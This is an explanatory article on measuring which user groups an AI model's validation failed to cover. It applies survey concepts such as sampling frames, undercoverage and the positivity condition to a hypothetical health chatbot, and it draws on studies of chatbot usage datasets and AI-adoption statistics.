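# How to measure which user groups an AI model's validation never covered

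## Target population, sampling frame and coverage error

Validation of an AI model is testing meant to show that the model works for the people it is for. A developer usually tests on data from some of those people and reports an average, such as the share of correct answers. The average describes the people in the data. Whether it also holds for everyone else depends on who had a way into the data, and the results are no help with that, since people who never took part leave no trace in them. (The "validation set" on which machine-learning engineers tune a model during development is something else.)

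Statisticians faced this problem long before AI developers did. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the modern debate to 1895, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that surveying a carefully chosen part of a population could replace a full count. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous, but by the 1920s the debate had shifted to how to choose the part. A 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman did much to settle that question in favour of random selection. Random selection from a complete list gives estimates that are right on average, but surveys seldom have a complete list, and some of the people selected never answer.

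Survey methodologists group these shortfalls under the term "total survey error". Groves and Lyberg's review, *Total survey error*, describes the concept as the central organising structure of their field, though most surveys never estimate its components because the work is too burdensome. They see its lasting value in planning surveys. Machine learning researchers have been slow to adopt it. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a guideline for work with population health surveys, criticises researchers for assuming that their results generalise, or checking only informally, without accounting for differences in sampling.

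In a hypothetical example, a company builds a chatbot that answers health questions for the adults of one country. The company recruits 2,000 people through an online testing platform. Each person asks one question, and clinicians mark each answer right or wrong.

| Group | Share of target population | People in test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64, majority language | 60% | 1,600 | 92% |
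| Aged 65 or over, majority language | 20% | 300 | 84% |
| Aged 18–64, minority language | 15% | 100 | 80% |
| Aged 65 or over, minority language | 5% | 0 | unknown |
| All | 100% | 2,000 | 90.2% |

The chatbot answered 1,804 of the 2,000 questions correctly, which gives the 90.2%. Each group in the table is a cell, defined by a combination of recorded characteristics. The fourth is an empty cell because it has people in the population but none in the test data. The uncovered share, the fraction of the target population that belongs to empty cells, is therefore 5%. The population shares are given in this example, but a real company would have to find them outside its own test data.

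### From population to scored item

Between the people a developer cares about and the figure in its report lie several steps, and people can drop out at each.

| In a survey | In AI validation | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All the people about whom the developer wants the results to hold | A vague or wrong definition |
| Sampling frame | The recruitment platform, customer log or patient register through which people could enter | Undercoverage, overcoverage |
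| Sample | The people invited or the log entries drawn, with their test items | Sampling error |
| Usable records | Items with a score and with the user's characteristics attached | Nonresponse |

Undercoverage occurs when the sampling frame omits some members of the target population, so they have no chance of being tested. It can be large even in well-funded government surveys. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990) put the undercoverage of Hispanic males aged 14 and over at 23% in the Current Population Survey, a major household survey.

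Overcoverage is the opposite fault, and writers disagree about what it includes. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology applies the word to people on the frame who do not belong to the target population. A University of Michigan glossary entry, *Coverage error*, calls those people "out-of-scope" and uses "overcoverage" only when one person appears on the frame several times. A testing platform can have both problems if some of its paid testers live outside the target country and others hold several accounts. Both problems make a test set appear to include more of the target population than it does, though neither excludes anyone from the frame.

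Sampling error is the chance difference between the people drawn and the frame they came from. In a probability sample, unlike a sample of volunteers from a platform, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so the developer can calculate how large this error is likely to be.

Nonresponse comes last, when people decline, give up halfway, or leave records that nobody can score. The 1990 committee counted it as a kind of coverage error, but *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) separates the two. In a web survey, undercoverage depends on whether people have internet access, and nonresponse depends on whether they are able and willing to take part. The distinction matters in practice because better pay or a shorter task may persuade the unwilling, but neither reaches people whom the platform cannot invite.

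*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed people who use AI chat assistants. No comprehensive sampling frame of these users exists, so the researchers recruited through professional networks and technology forums, chiefly on Reddit. They received 388 responses, of which 262 had usable answers on demographics and choice of model, and 180 were complete. In the resulting sample, 79.5% used an AI chat assistant every day. Someone who tries a chatbot twice a year and has never opened Reddit had almost no chance of being included, and counting completed questionnaires would not detect this coverage error.

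Unlike most surveys, an AI test set samples questions as well as people, which complicates coverage. Many test sets contain only prompts and no users. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation that draws prompts from places where real people ask questions, from experts, and from synthetic generation to fill gaps. Such a mixture can cover every topic on a list and still leave out users. When a clinician writes the question she imagines an older minority-language speaker would ask, the test covers the topic, but the phrasing, misspellings and unclear intent are her guesses about how that speaker would write.

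People can also be recorded in the wrong group, which alone can make a cell look full or empty. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) writes the error for one person as (1 − *I*) + *I* × *D*, where *I* is 1 if the census captured the person and *D* is 1 if it assigned that person to the wrong area. The error is therefore 1 if the census missed the person or put them in the wrong area, and 0 otherwise. For the chatbot, the equivalent of a wrong area is a tester of 68 who gives her age as 60, or a bilingual man whom the platform lists under the majority language because he signed up in it.

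Validation coverage depends on the data used to test a model, which may differ from the data used to train it. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) call the people a model meets after release its use population, and divide the development population into training, testing and external benchmark populations. If development data include too little of some group, the model can fail for that group, which they call representation bias. Evaluation bias occurs when the testing or benchmark populations do not equally represent the parts of the use population, so a failure may go unseen. Either bias can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot trained on plenty of text by older minority-language speakers may serve them well, but the company has no evidence of this if its tests leave them out. If the chatbot was trained on no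 such text, a test that included these speakers would have exposed the problem. The size of the training data therefore doesn't show which groups the tests covered.

### The coverage-bias identity

How wrong can an average be when part of the population is missing from it? Divide the target population into covered and uncovered people. Let *w* be the uncovered share, *C* the mean among covered people, *U* the mean among uncovered people and *P* the mean of the whole population. The whole is the weighted sum of its parts:

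*P* = (1 − *w*)*C* + *wU*

Subtract both sides from *C*:

*C* − *P* = *C* − (1 − *w*)*C* − *wU* = *w*(*C* − *U*)

Coverage bias is the mean accuracy among covered people minus the mean accuracy in the whole population. It equals the uncovered share of the population times the difference between the covered and uncovered means. This follows from arithmetic and needs no assumption about how accuracy varies among people. Chen, Li and Wu (2023) obtain the same expression for surveys of volunteers in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*.

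In the example, *w* is 0.05. With the three covered cells weighted by their true proportions, the covered mean is (0.60 × 92 + 0.20 × 84 + 0.15 × 80) / 0.95, or 88.4%. The raw figure of 90.2% is higher because the company tested too many younger majority-language speakers. *U* is unknown, but if it were 70%, the coverage bias would be 0.05 × (88.4 − 70), or about 0.9 percentage points, and the true accuracy for the whole population would be 87.5%. If *U* were the same as the covered mean, the bias would be zero.

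An error of 0.9 points is trivial for the average, but the people in the empty cell would get 70% accuracy from a product that the company advertises at 90.2%. A small group cannot move an average far however badly the model performs for it, so a small coverage bias is poor evidence that the missing group is well served. Coverage bias is also specific to each statistic, so omitting the same people might distort the chatbot's measured accuracy but not its average response time.

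Outside data can supply *w*, but the other factor in the product, *U*, is harder to obtain, as Uruguay's 2023 census shows. Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026) report in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* that the census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In Montevideo it missed about 18% of the poorest stratum and 3% of the richest, so the people enumerators reached were better off on average than the country as a whole. The statistical office used government records to add about 350,000 missing people to the count. Those records gave sex, age and rough location but lacked about a hundred of the census's core variables, including education and housing, so the office knew how many people it had missed and roughly who they were, but not how they would have answered.

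The bias was present in the census file even though it held more than three million records. The bias, *w*(*C* − *U*), does not depend on the number of people tested. If the company draws more testers from the same frame, its estimate gets closer to *C* rather than to the true value. Suppose that it samples the three covered cells in their true proportions. With 2,000 testers, the 95% margin of error around 88.4% is about 1.4 points, wide enough to include the true 87.5%. With 200,000 testers, the margin shrinks to about 0.14 points and the interval excludes the true value. The larger test costs a hundred times as much and makes the company more confident in a wrong figure. Chasalow and Levy recount that the pollster George Gallup similarly blamed a fixation with sample size for the failure of the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll, which predicted the wrong winner of the 1936 US presidential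 election.

### Absence, underrepresentation and change over time

Younger minority-language speakers are underrepresented because they make up 15% of the target population but only 5% of the test set. The 100 members in the test set give an estimate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The company can give this rough estimate more weight in the average, but it can't do the same for the empty cell, which has no estimate.

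Both faults push the raw figure in the same direction here. If accuracy in the empty cell were 70%, the raw 90.2% would overstate the true figure by 2.7 points, with 1.8 due to underrepresentation (90.2 against 88.4) and 0.9 to absence. Ferreira and Goyeneche give a second formula that covers both faults. It states that the bias is approximately the covariance between each person's chance of entering the data and the outcome, divided by the average chance. A raw accuracy figure is therefore too high whenever the people who are easiest to recruit are also the people for whom the model works best, which is reasonable to suspect when a chatbot is tested online.

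The positivity condition rules out absence by requiring that every kind of person in the target population have some chance of being in the data. For probability surveys, Chen and colleagues equate it with a complete sampling frame and no "hardcore" nonrespondents, people who would never answer. They add that volunteer samples typically violate it. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023), a critique of the claim that AI models improve predictably with more data, argues that even if every possible user had a non-zero chance of appearing in the training or evaluation data, any actual sample would rarely if ever contain reliable data on all of them.

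A group can therefore be missing because it had no chance of being sampled, or because it had a small chance and happened not to be drawn. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call the first case a deterministic violation and the second a stochastic one. They write about causal inference in epidemiology, where some kinds of patient may never receive a treatment, but they note that selection bias and generalisation rest on the same condition. In their worked table, all 15 people of one type took the same action. The alternative may have been impossible for them, or each may have had a 1% chance of taking it, in which case there is still about an 86% chance that none of the 15 would. The data are consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

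The chatbot's empty cell has the same ambiguity. If the company had drawn 2,000 people at random from the whole population, it would have expected about 100 older minority-language speakers, and a count of zero would have been almost impossible, so bad luck in a fair draw does not explain their absence. They may have had no chance of being recruited, perhaps because they could not use the platform. Chen and colleagues give the example of a survey that requires a computer and internet access. Or they may have had a very small chance. If each recruit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an older minority-language speaker, a test set of 2,000 people would contain none about four times in five.

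The company's next step depends on whether people had a small chance of entering the test set or no chance at all. A test set of 200,000 would include about 20 such people if their chance was small, but still none if it was zero. For people with no chance of selection, Zivich and colleagues offer less satisfactory remedies: narrowing the target population, asking a different question of the data (such as estimating bounds), or relying on a model's assumptions about people nobody observed.

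A cell that contains participants can still leave out part of its group. All 300 older majority-language speakers came through an online platform, so older people without internet access had no chance of being sampled. The 5% counts only absences that the recorded characteristics reveal, so it omits these people because their cell is not empty. The share of the population that had no chance of being sampled may well be larger than 5%.

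A test that covers everyone on the day it takes place can go out of date as the users, or what they ask, change. Suppose that a year after launch, minority-language speakers under 65 have grown from 15% to 25% of the chatbot's users, and majority-language speakers of the same age have fallen from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy drops by 1.2 points, though the model is the same and no new group has appeared. The company can correct the figure using only updated population shares. But if it launches in a second country, or patients begin to ask about a drug that did not exist at the time of the test, the company needs new test data. The evaluation in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* keeps about 65% of its prompts fixed so that results stay comparable from one cycle to the next, and refreshes the rest to allow for such changes.

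### Conflicting senses of "representative"

Developers who want to reassure readers on these points tend to call their data representative, but the word has had too many meanings to offer much reassurance. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from a list of its uses that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller drew up in 1979. A representative sample may be a miniature of the population with every group in its true proportion, a sample that covers every relevant group in any proportion, a set of typical cases, or a sample that no selective force has shaped. Writers also sometimes use the word only to praise their data, without giving a reason.

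Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then looked for these senses in 108 papers that introduced data sets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Coverage appeared in 66 of the papers, the miniature in 15 and the bare assertion in 10. Some papers used more than one sense.

Designing a test set for coverage conflicts with making it a miniature of the population. For 2,000 testers, a miniature of the chatbot's population would hold 1,200, 400, 300 and 100 people in the four cells. A test set built for coverage might hold 500 in each, which would measure the smallest group far more precisely, but its raw average would not describe the population without reweighting. The term "representation bias" also has conflicting meanings. Chasalow and Levy find it used both for a sample out of proportion to the population and for a small group getting worse results even when the sample is in proportion.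 A miniature has no representation bias in the first sense but may have a lot of it in the second.

The company's actual test set, with counts of 1,600, 300, 100 and 0 across the four groups, is neither a miniature of its user population nor a sample that covers every group. The company could still call it representative in the sense of typical, because most users are under 65 and speak the majority language, but few readers would guess that one user in twenty belongs to a group nobody tested. Kruskal and Mosteller advised using "representative" only alongside a description of how the sample was drawn. For an AI developer, that means naming the sampling frame and reporting the count for every group, including zeros.

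## Naming the intended users and tracing who could enter the test data

To identify which groups a test missed, the developer first defines in writing the target population it should have covered. The developer then reconstructs the sampling frame, the set of people who could have entered the test data, mostly from documents such as recruitment notices and cleaning scripts.

### Choosing the target population

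The company with the health chatbot chose its intended users, the adults of one country. It could instead have chosen the chatbot's current users, its future users, or the people who never use it but are affected by its answers. The choice affects which groups count as missing.

Current users are the easiest to count. Suppose that six months after launch, older minority-language speakers make up 1% of them. The same test then leaves out 1% of current users but still 5% of adults. If the chatbot serves this group so badly that every member gives up, the uncovered share of current users falls to zero, and the test appears to cover everyone even though the product failed this group.

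Real usage data can lead to the same mistake. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. They left out anyone with fewer than five conversations because they wanted repeat users. That suits their question, but a developer who used the same rule for validation would drop everyone who got poor answers and quit before a fifth conversation. They also found that English was overrepresented among users in Asia and Africa and that languages the models handled badly were especially scarce, so who appears in usage data depends partly on what current models do well.

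Defining users as the people the company intends to serve avoids this circularity, because it includes people who have never opened the chatbot. The company must then learn about them from sources other than its own logs.

Coverage is even harder to check for people who are affected by the model but don't use it. When a 45-year-old woman asks the chatbot about her mother's tablets, the log shows the daughter's age group instead of the patient's. To check coverage of patients, the company would have to record whom each question concerns as well as who typed it. Children would then become a group that the test might miss, although leaving them out is not a gap when the test covers only adult users.

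Future users may differ from present ones even if no individual user changes their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 Copilot users and also sampled conversations from the whole service between April and September 2024. Across the service, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. Individual users' habits barely changed, and the shift came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

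A usable definition of the intended users specifies the people, the place, the period and the languages. For the chatbot, the intended users might be all adults who live in the country during the two years after launch, whichever of the two languages they speak, with each person counted once.

### Source users and target users

Published test sets seldom define their intended users. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) distinguish source users, whose content and judgments go into a test set, from target users, whose needs its scores should reflect. Two annotators read the documentation of 16 resources and scored each kind of information 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned, and 2 if it was "operationalized", meaning readers could inspect something concrete such as a metadata field or a rule. All 16 resources scored 2 for source users and 1 for target users. For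 example, a medical benchmark might identify the examinations that supplied its questions but only mention clinicians. No resource tied its scores to a defined set of people or settings.

The scoring partly explains why this result is so neat. A resource could score a 2 for source users by naming Reddit or Wikipedia as its origin, though neither name identifies who wrote the material. Five of the 16 resources are collections of captioned web images. At least one of these, CC12M, was built for training models, so its lack of a target population for test scores is unsurprising. The other 11 are text benchmarks, including the widely used MMLU and GSM8K. Without a defined target population, nobody can calculate an uncovered share for any of them.

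### People, accounts, conversations and questions

The definition of the target population also sets the unit to be counted, and logs rarely use the same one. They are more likely to record accounts, conversations or questions than people, and a group's share can differ greatly depending on the unit. For example, if every adult in the country uses the chatbot but some ask far more questions than others, the frequent users will make up a larger share of the questions than of the adults.

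| Group | Share of people | Questions per person each month | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64, majority language | 60% | 8 | 76.8% |
| Aged 65 or over, majority language | 20% | 4 | 12.8% |
| Aged 18–64, minority language | 15% | 4 | 9.6% |
| Aged 65 or over, minority language | 5% | 1 | 0.8% |

The empty cell holds 5% of the people and 0.8% of the questions. Average accuracy in the covered cells is 88.4% when weighted by people and 89.8% when weighted by questions, because the chatbot serves its heaviest users best. Weighting by questions is right for predicting how many wrong answers the chatbot will give in a month, but supporting a claim that it works for the country's adults requires weighting by people.

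Accounts are a poor substitute for people, since some people have several and others have none and borrow a relative's. Internet addresses are worse, since many people can share one. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, requires no account, so researchers treat each scrambled internet address as a user. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, such as those that appeared in more than three countries or had more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 addresses they removed were about 0.2% of the total but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about 21%. Some may have been universities and others automated scripts. Even with these addresses removed, Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that WildChat overrepresents highly active, proficient users.

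A developer who builds a test set from logs can limit the problem by sampling users first and then taking a fixed number of questions from each. The chatbot company in effect did this by taking one question from each tester.

### Tracing the frame

After choosing a target and a unit, the developer can trace how a person would have entered the test data and write down whom each filter removes entirely. Filters that only make entry less likely belong in a separate column. The record for the chatbot test might look like this.

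| Filter | Rule in the chatbot test | Whom it removes entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Testing takes place online | Adults who are offline |
| Language | Instructions exist only in the majority language | Adults who cannot read that language |
| Age limit | The platform accepts members aged 18 to 80 | Adults over 80 |
| Platform membership | Invitations go only to members | Adults who had not joined by that day |
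| Consent | Testers must let the company keep their questions | People who refuse |
| Data cleaning | The platform rejects accounts that share an internet address | Many care-home residents and some couples |
| Correct answer | Testers must ask something that clinicians can mark | No person, but every question without an agreed answer |

The same person can fail several filters. Suppose that of every 1,000 older minority-language speakers, 400 are offline and 500 cannot read the majority language, including 250 who fall into both groups. The two filters together remove 650 people in either order, but the order changes how many losses the company attributes to each. If it applies the internet filter first, it will attribute 400 losses to internet access and 250 to language; in the other order, it will attribute 500 to language and 150 to internet access. Translating the instructions would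 bring back only 250 people, because the other 250 who need a translation are offline. The remaining 350 could have read the instructions online but none of them took part, so a later filter must have removed them, most likely platform membership.

Internet access is rarely equal across groups. Internet World Stats estimated in *Internet World Users by Language* (2020) that 77.5% of the world's English speakers were online, compared with 60.1% of Chinese speakers.

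Researchers often add a language filter for convenience. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of a million conversations from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses only the 777,453 conversations tagged as English, because its list of hostile words is in English. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also limits its results to English conversations. Such a filter excludes people who write only in other languages. It keeps bilingual people who write in English, but the language of a prompt is weak evidence of the user's language. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that many bilingual people may write to chatbots in English even when it is not their first language.

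Recruitment can limit participants' ages even without a written rule. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track their emotions. Most researchers had recruited on university campuses. One study concerned people under 18, and one, with two participants, concerned people over 60. Ten studies did not report ages, so this row of the table would stay blank for them.

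The choice of platform affects who enters the data as much as any explicit rule does. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that French accounts for only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. It describes a similar site, run by the French government, that has gathered several hundred thousand French prompts and interactions. Japanese makes up 18.0% of the conversations in *ShareChat* (2025), and Russian makes up 11.4% of the prompts in *Search Arena* (2025). All these collections record people talking to chatbots, but each has the language mix of the people its platform attracted.

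Asking for consent removes people who refuse from the test data, usually without recording who they were. *WildChat* (2024) reports that visitors to its chatbot had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm a second time before they could chat. Nobody can compare those who accepted with those who left. For a health chatbot, the share who refuse probably depends on the topic, since someone with a question about an HIV test has more reason to refuse than someone with a question about hay fever.

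### Small groups lost in data cleaning

Some people pass every earlier filter but are removed when an analyst cleans the data. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove conversations that contained personal information before releasing the collection. This protects users, but it disproportionately excludes those who describe their circumstances in detail. Analysts also often delete small groups or merge them into a category such as "other".

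In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), Simson, Fabris and Kern measured how often studies delete or merge racial groups in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores from the US justice system that sorts people into six racial categories. They could reconstruct how 59 publications handled race. Of these, 38 deleted groups, 20 merged them and 1 kept all six. Only that one kept Asian and Native American people as separate groups. The publications date from 2021 or earlier, but a check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices. All 59 are studies of algorithmic fairness, so their authors had more reason than most to pay attention to small groups.

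Either habit would distort the chatbot's results. Deleting every group with fewer than 150 testers removes the 100 younger minority-language speakers, which raises the headline accuracy from 90.2% to 90.7% and the uncovered share from 5% to 20%. Merging distorts the coverage figure more because it hides the gap. Suppose an analyst keeps younger majority-language speakers separate and merges everyone else into one group, with 400 testers, an accuracy of 83% and 40% of the population. No cell is empty any more, so the uncovered share falls from 5% to zero, although the company has tested no one new.

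Cleaning choices can also change which model a developer picks. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that had prepared the same Portuguese bank's marketing data in seven different ways. The researchers then ranked 13 models on each version. Rankings by predictive performance agreed fairly well between versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but rankings by fairness had an average correlation of only 0.04.

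There can be good reasons to suppress small groups. Daepp and Slaughter, for example, dropped countries with fewer than 50 users to protect privacy. A developer that does the same can still report that it removed a group and the group's size in the population, since neither fact exposes anyone.

The safeguard is to count the questions left after every step. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) does this for its revision of SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The revision cut the set to 1,000 questions, and the paper lists how many remained after each stage. One stage removed 809 questions because the publishers of the reference pages had restricted how AI companies could use their sites, a reason unrelated to the questions' quality. To check coverage, the developer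 would also break each count down by group.

### Questions without an accepted answer

A test that scores answers as right or wrong can only use questions with a known right answer. One part of the benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions that interest many users and have answers supported by Wikipedia. This excludes questions that matter only to a small community or whose answers aren't in Wikipedia. The chatbot company would likewise have to leave out questions from older minority-language speakers about a herbal remedy that no clinical guideline covers.

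SimpleQA, whose questions must have a single, indisputable answer, shows what such a rule can let through. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined all 4,326 questions and found 128 about Colombia, of which 117 ask when a municipality was founded. Colombia looks well covered if questions are counted by country, but almost all of its questions test one kind of administrative record. Apart from the Colombian questions, the set has 234 on the Global South, or 5.4% of the total.

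Haas and colleagues counted 119 such questions rather than 117, a trivial difference. Zahra and colleagues' explanation that the cluster came from one contributor is less certain. OpenAI released no identifiers for the people who wrote the questions, and Haas and colleagues say only that similar questions often seem to come from the same person. Whoever wrote them, the questions reflect the interests of source users and are not evidence of what Colombians ask a chatbot or how well it answers them.

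Even when a question makes it into the test data, its answer key may accept only one group's conventions. Nayeem and Rafiei took 12 answers that receive full marks on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and changed only the spelling or the date order. The official exact-match scorer accepted a third of the changed answers. The sample is tiny, but this fault is easy to check for in any answer key.

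### Testing a reported language gap

Zahra and colleagues also drew 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that 76.3% were in English, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. The researchers conclude that Chatbot Arena, the public model ranking that shares a website with the dataset, reflects the preferences of English-speaking early adopters.

The 76.3% figure is accurate as a description of the dataset. Zahra and colleagues call their sample of 600 conversations stratified but don't name the strata. However, counting the English tags in the full dataset gives 77.7%, and the difference is well within the sampling error for a sample of that size.

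However, Zheng and colleagues collected the data between April and August 2023. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that two later collections from the same Arena are about 54–58% English, and *Search Arena* reports 56.4%. Against the same baseline, the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 30. That is still large, but quoting the 2023 figure as a description of chatbot use today overstates the gap.

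Zahra and colleagues credit the baseline to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but their reference list includes none of its publications. The list does include Internet World Stats, whose March 2020 page gives exactly the same shares for English and Chinese. The comparison is therefore between chats from 2023 and internet users from 2020. Funredes' *Indicators of Languages in the Internet* (2022) puts English speakers, including second-language speakers, at only 18% of internet users. Using that figure would widen the gap.

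A newer estimate would still use internet users as a stand-in for AI users, which is the more basic problem. Many people online do not use chatbots, and those who do may not write in their first language. A Hindi speaker who types in English adds to the English share, so the gap mixes people who never came to the site with people who came and switched languages. The comparison also sets conversations against people, and the dataset holds nearly five conversations for every IP address. If English speakers chat more often than others, they make up less than 76.3% of users. The data also do not show who voted in the Arena, because they record no votes and include chats with a single model, where there was nothing to vote on.

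Internet users would be a reasonable comparison group for a developer who intends a model for everyone online. They are the wrong group for a model intended for current AI users, and irrelevant to the chatbot company, which serves one country in two languages.

Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once in the 600 conversations. At that rate, the full million would contain roughly 1,700 conversations in each language, so speakers of these languages could enter the data and are underrepresented rather than absent. Every conversation in the dataset has a language tag, so a full count would give the exact number of conversations in each language, though not the number of people.

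## Finding outside data on the population

To learn that older minority-language speakers make up 5% of adults, the chatbot company needs outside data on the population, which statisticians call auxiliary data. The source has to give each group's share of the population, using the same characteristics that the company recorded for its testers, defined the same way. Suppose a census asks which language people speak at home, but the testing platform records the language of each account. A bilingual 70-year-old woman may then count as a minority-language speaker in the census but a majority-language speaker in the test data, so the test will seem to have reached fewer minority-language speakers than it did.

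Mismatched definitions can also hide a difference. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users aged 18–24 send just under half of all ChatGPT messages in India, and calls this broadly consistent with the 40% of Indians who are under 25. But the 40% includes children, while OpenAI's data excludes users under 18. If Indians under 25 were spread evenly by age, those aged 18–24 would be about 11% of the population and 16% of adults, so their share of messages would be about three times their share of adults. Some of that excess may come from young users sending more messages each, since OpenAI counted messages rather than people.

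Each type of auxiliary data misses different people.

| Type | What it counts | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Residents and their households | People whom enumerators cannot find or who avoid officials |
| Probability survey | A random sample of residents, weighted to match the population | People who decline or do not speak the survey's language |
| Telecommunications statistics | People with internet access | Offline people, who appear only as a remainder |
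| Company usage report | Accounts or messages on one company's product | Non-users and customers of rival products |
| Web-traffic panel | Website visits by people who allow tracking | People who use only apps or refuse tracking |
| Software telemetry | Activity on devices that send usage data to a manufacturer | People without such a device and those who opt out |

Telecommunications statistics are most useful for checking an online sampling frame. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts internet access at 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the Global South, using International Telecommunication Union data. A developer that recruits testers online in the Global South therefore excludes about a third of the population before applying any other filter.

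The chatbot is for all adults, so a census or a large government survey is the natural comparison. A developer whose target population is people who already use AI needs statistics on AI use, which differ widely between sources.

### Four ways of counting AI users

In March 2026 the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,021 US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Half had used at least one. The respondents belonged to a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses at random, so AI enthusiasts could not volunteer for it.

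Ipsos (2026) conducted the survey only in English, so adults who speak only Spanish could not take part. It weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but not language. Hispanic adults who speak English therefore represent those who do not. An online panel can also miss people without internet access. Pew Research Center (2026) interviews some members of its panel by telephone, and until 2024 it gave tablets and data plans to members without internet at home.

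Microsoft's estimate for the same quarter is much lower, at 31.3% of Americans aged 15–64. It should have been higher than the survey figure, because Microsoft counted use over a whole quarter and left out people over 64, who use AI less. Part of the gap probably comes from what counts as use. In the survey, 21% of adults reported using Google's Gemini, and 47% of those users said they had seen an AI-generated summary above ordinary search results. If none of them had used AI in any other way, removing them would lower the 50% by about 10 points, roughly half the gap. AI features in other software, faulty memories and errors in Microsoft's method could explain the rest.

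Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe that method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. Microsoft observes visits to AI sites mainly on Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data. It multiplies the share of these users who visit AI sites by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. To add phones, it assumes that the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic is the same for AI as for the whole internet. It then subtracts people who use AI on both, assuming that using it on a computer and using it on a phone are statistically independent. If 20% of people used AI on computers and 15% on phones, the overlap would be 3% and the total 32%. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the correct total would be 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than they assume.

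Microsoft also drops anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to all tracked activity, not just AI use. The estimate in effect assumes that people who rarely use a computer are as likely to use AI as those who use one regularly.

Misra and colleagues use a regional average for countries with too little data, so Burundi and Ethiopia have the same figure for AI use, 6.37%. They also divide each country's figure by the share of its people who are online, which implies that 55% of internet users in Burundi use AI, compared with 46% in Norway. Because Burundi's 55% comes from dividing a regional average by a national share, it is not a suitable benchmark for developers.

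Web traffic gives another estimate. For *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), the AI team of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini using data from Similarweb, an analytics firm that tracks a panel of internet users. Across the countries studied, an average of 27% of the population used these sites in the last quarter of 2025, while Microsoft's average was 30%. An EU survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found just under 33% among people aged 16–74. The OECD team says its figure is lower mainly because its narrower definition excludes people who use only the apps. It also reports a correlation of 0.78 between its country estimates and Microsoft's. This supports the ranking of countries more than the percentages themselves, since the correlation would be the same if one set of estimates were 10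 points too low everywhere.

The OECD figures give rates by age. In February 2026, more than half of people aged 25–34 used the chatbot websites, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. Microsoft's estimates stop at age 64, so they couldn't be used for half of the chatbot company's cells.

OpenAI publishes data on who its users are, not on what share of a population uses AI. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages sent through individual accounts up to September 2026, excluding business accounts and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI infers users' gender from their first names because it does not ask for it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people with typically feminine names now account for most usage worldwide, but the OECD team finds that men use chatbots at a slightly higher rate than women in most of its countries. Both findings could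 be right, because OpenAI's data cover more countries and include its app. However, OpenAI's data also leave out everyone whose name the company cannot classify.

OpenAI also reports that more than half of active users mostly write in a language other than English. This is a better baseline for the language gap in chatbot datasets than a count of everyone online. The later Arena collections are about 54–58% English, so against this baseline their gap may be far smaller than the comparison with internet users suggested. However, the Arena figures count conversations rather than users.

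Users of one AI service can differ greatly from AI users in general. Epoch AI pooled three surveys from March and April 2026 and found that 79.8% of weekly Claude users lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 36.5% of Meta AI users and 50% of US adults. The Claude figure rests on 201 people, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 75.2% to 84.4%, far above the other two figures. A developer should therefore avoid using data on AI users in general to estimate who its own customers are.

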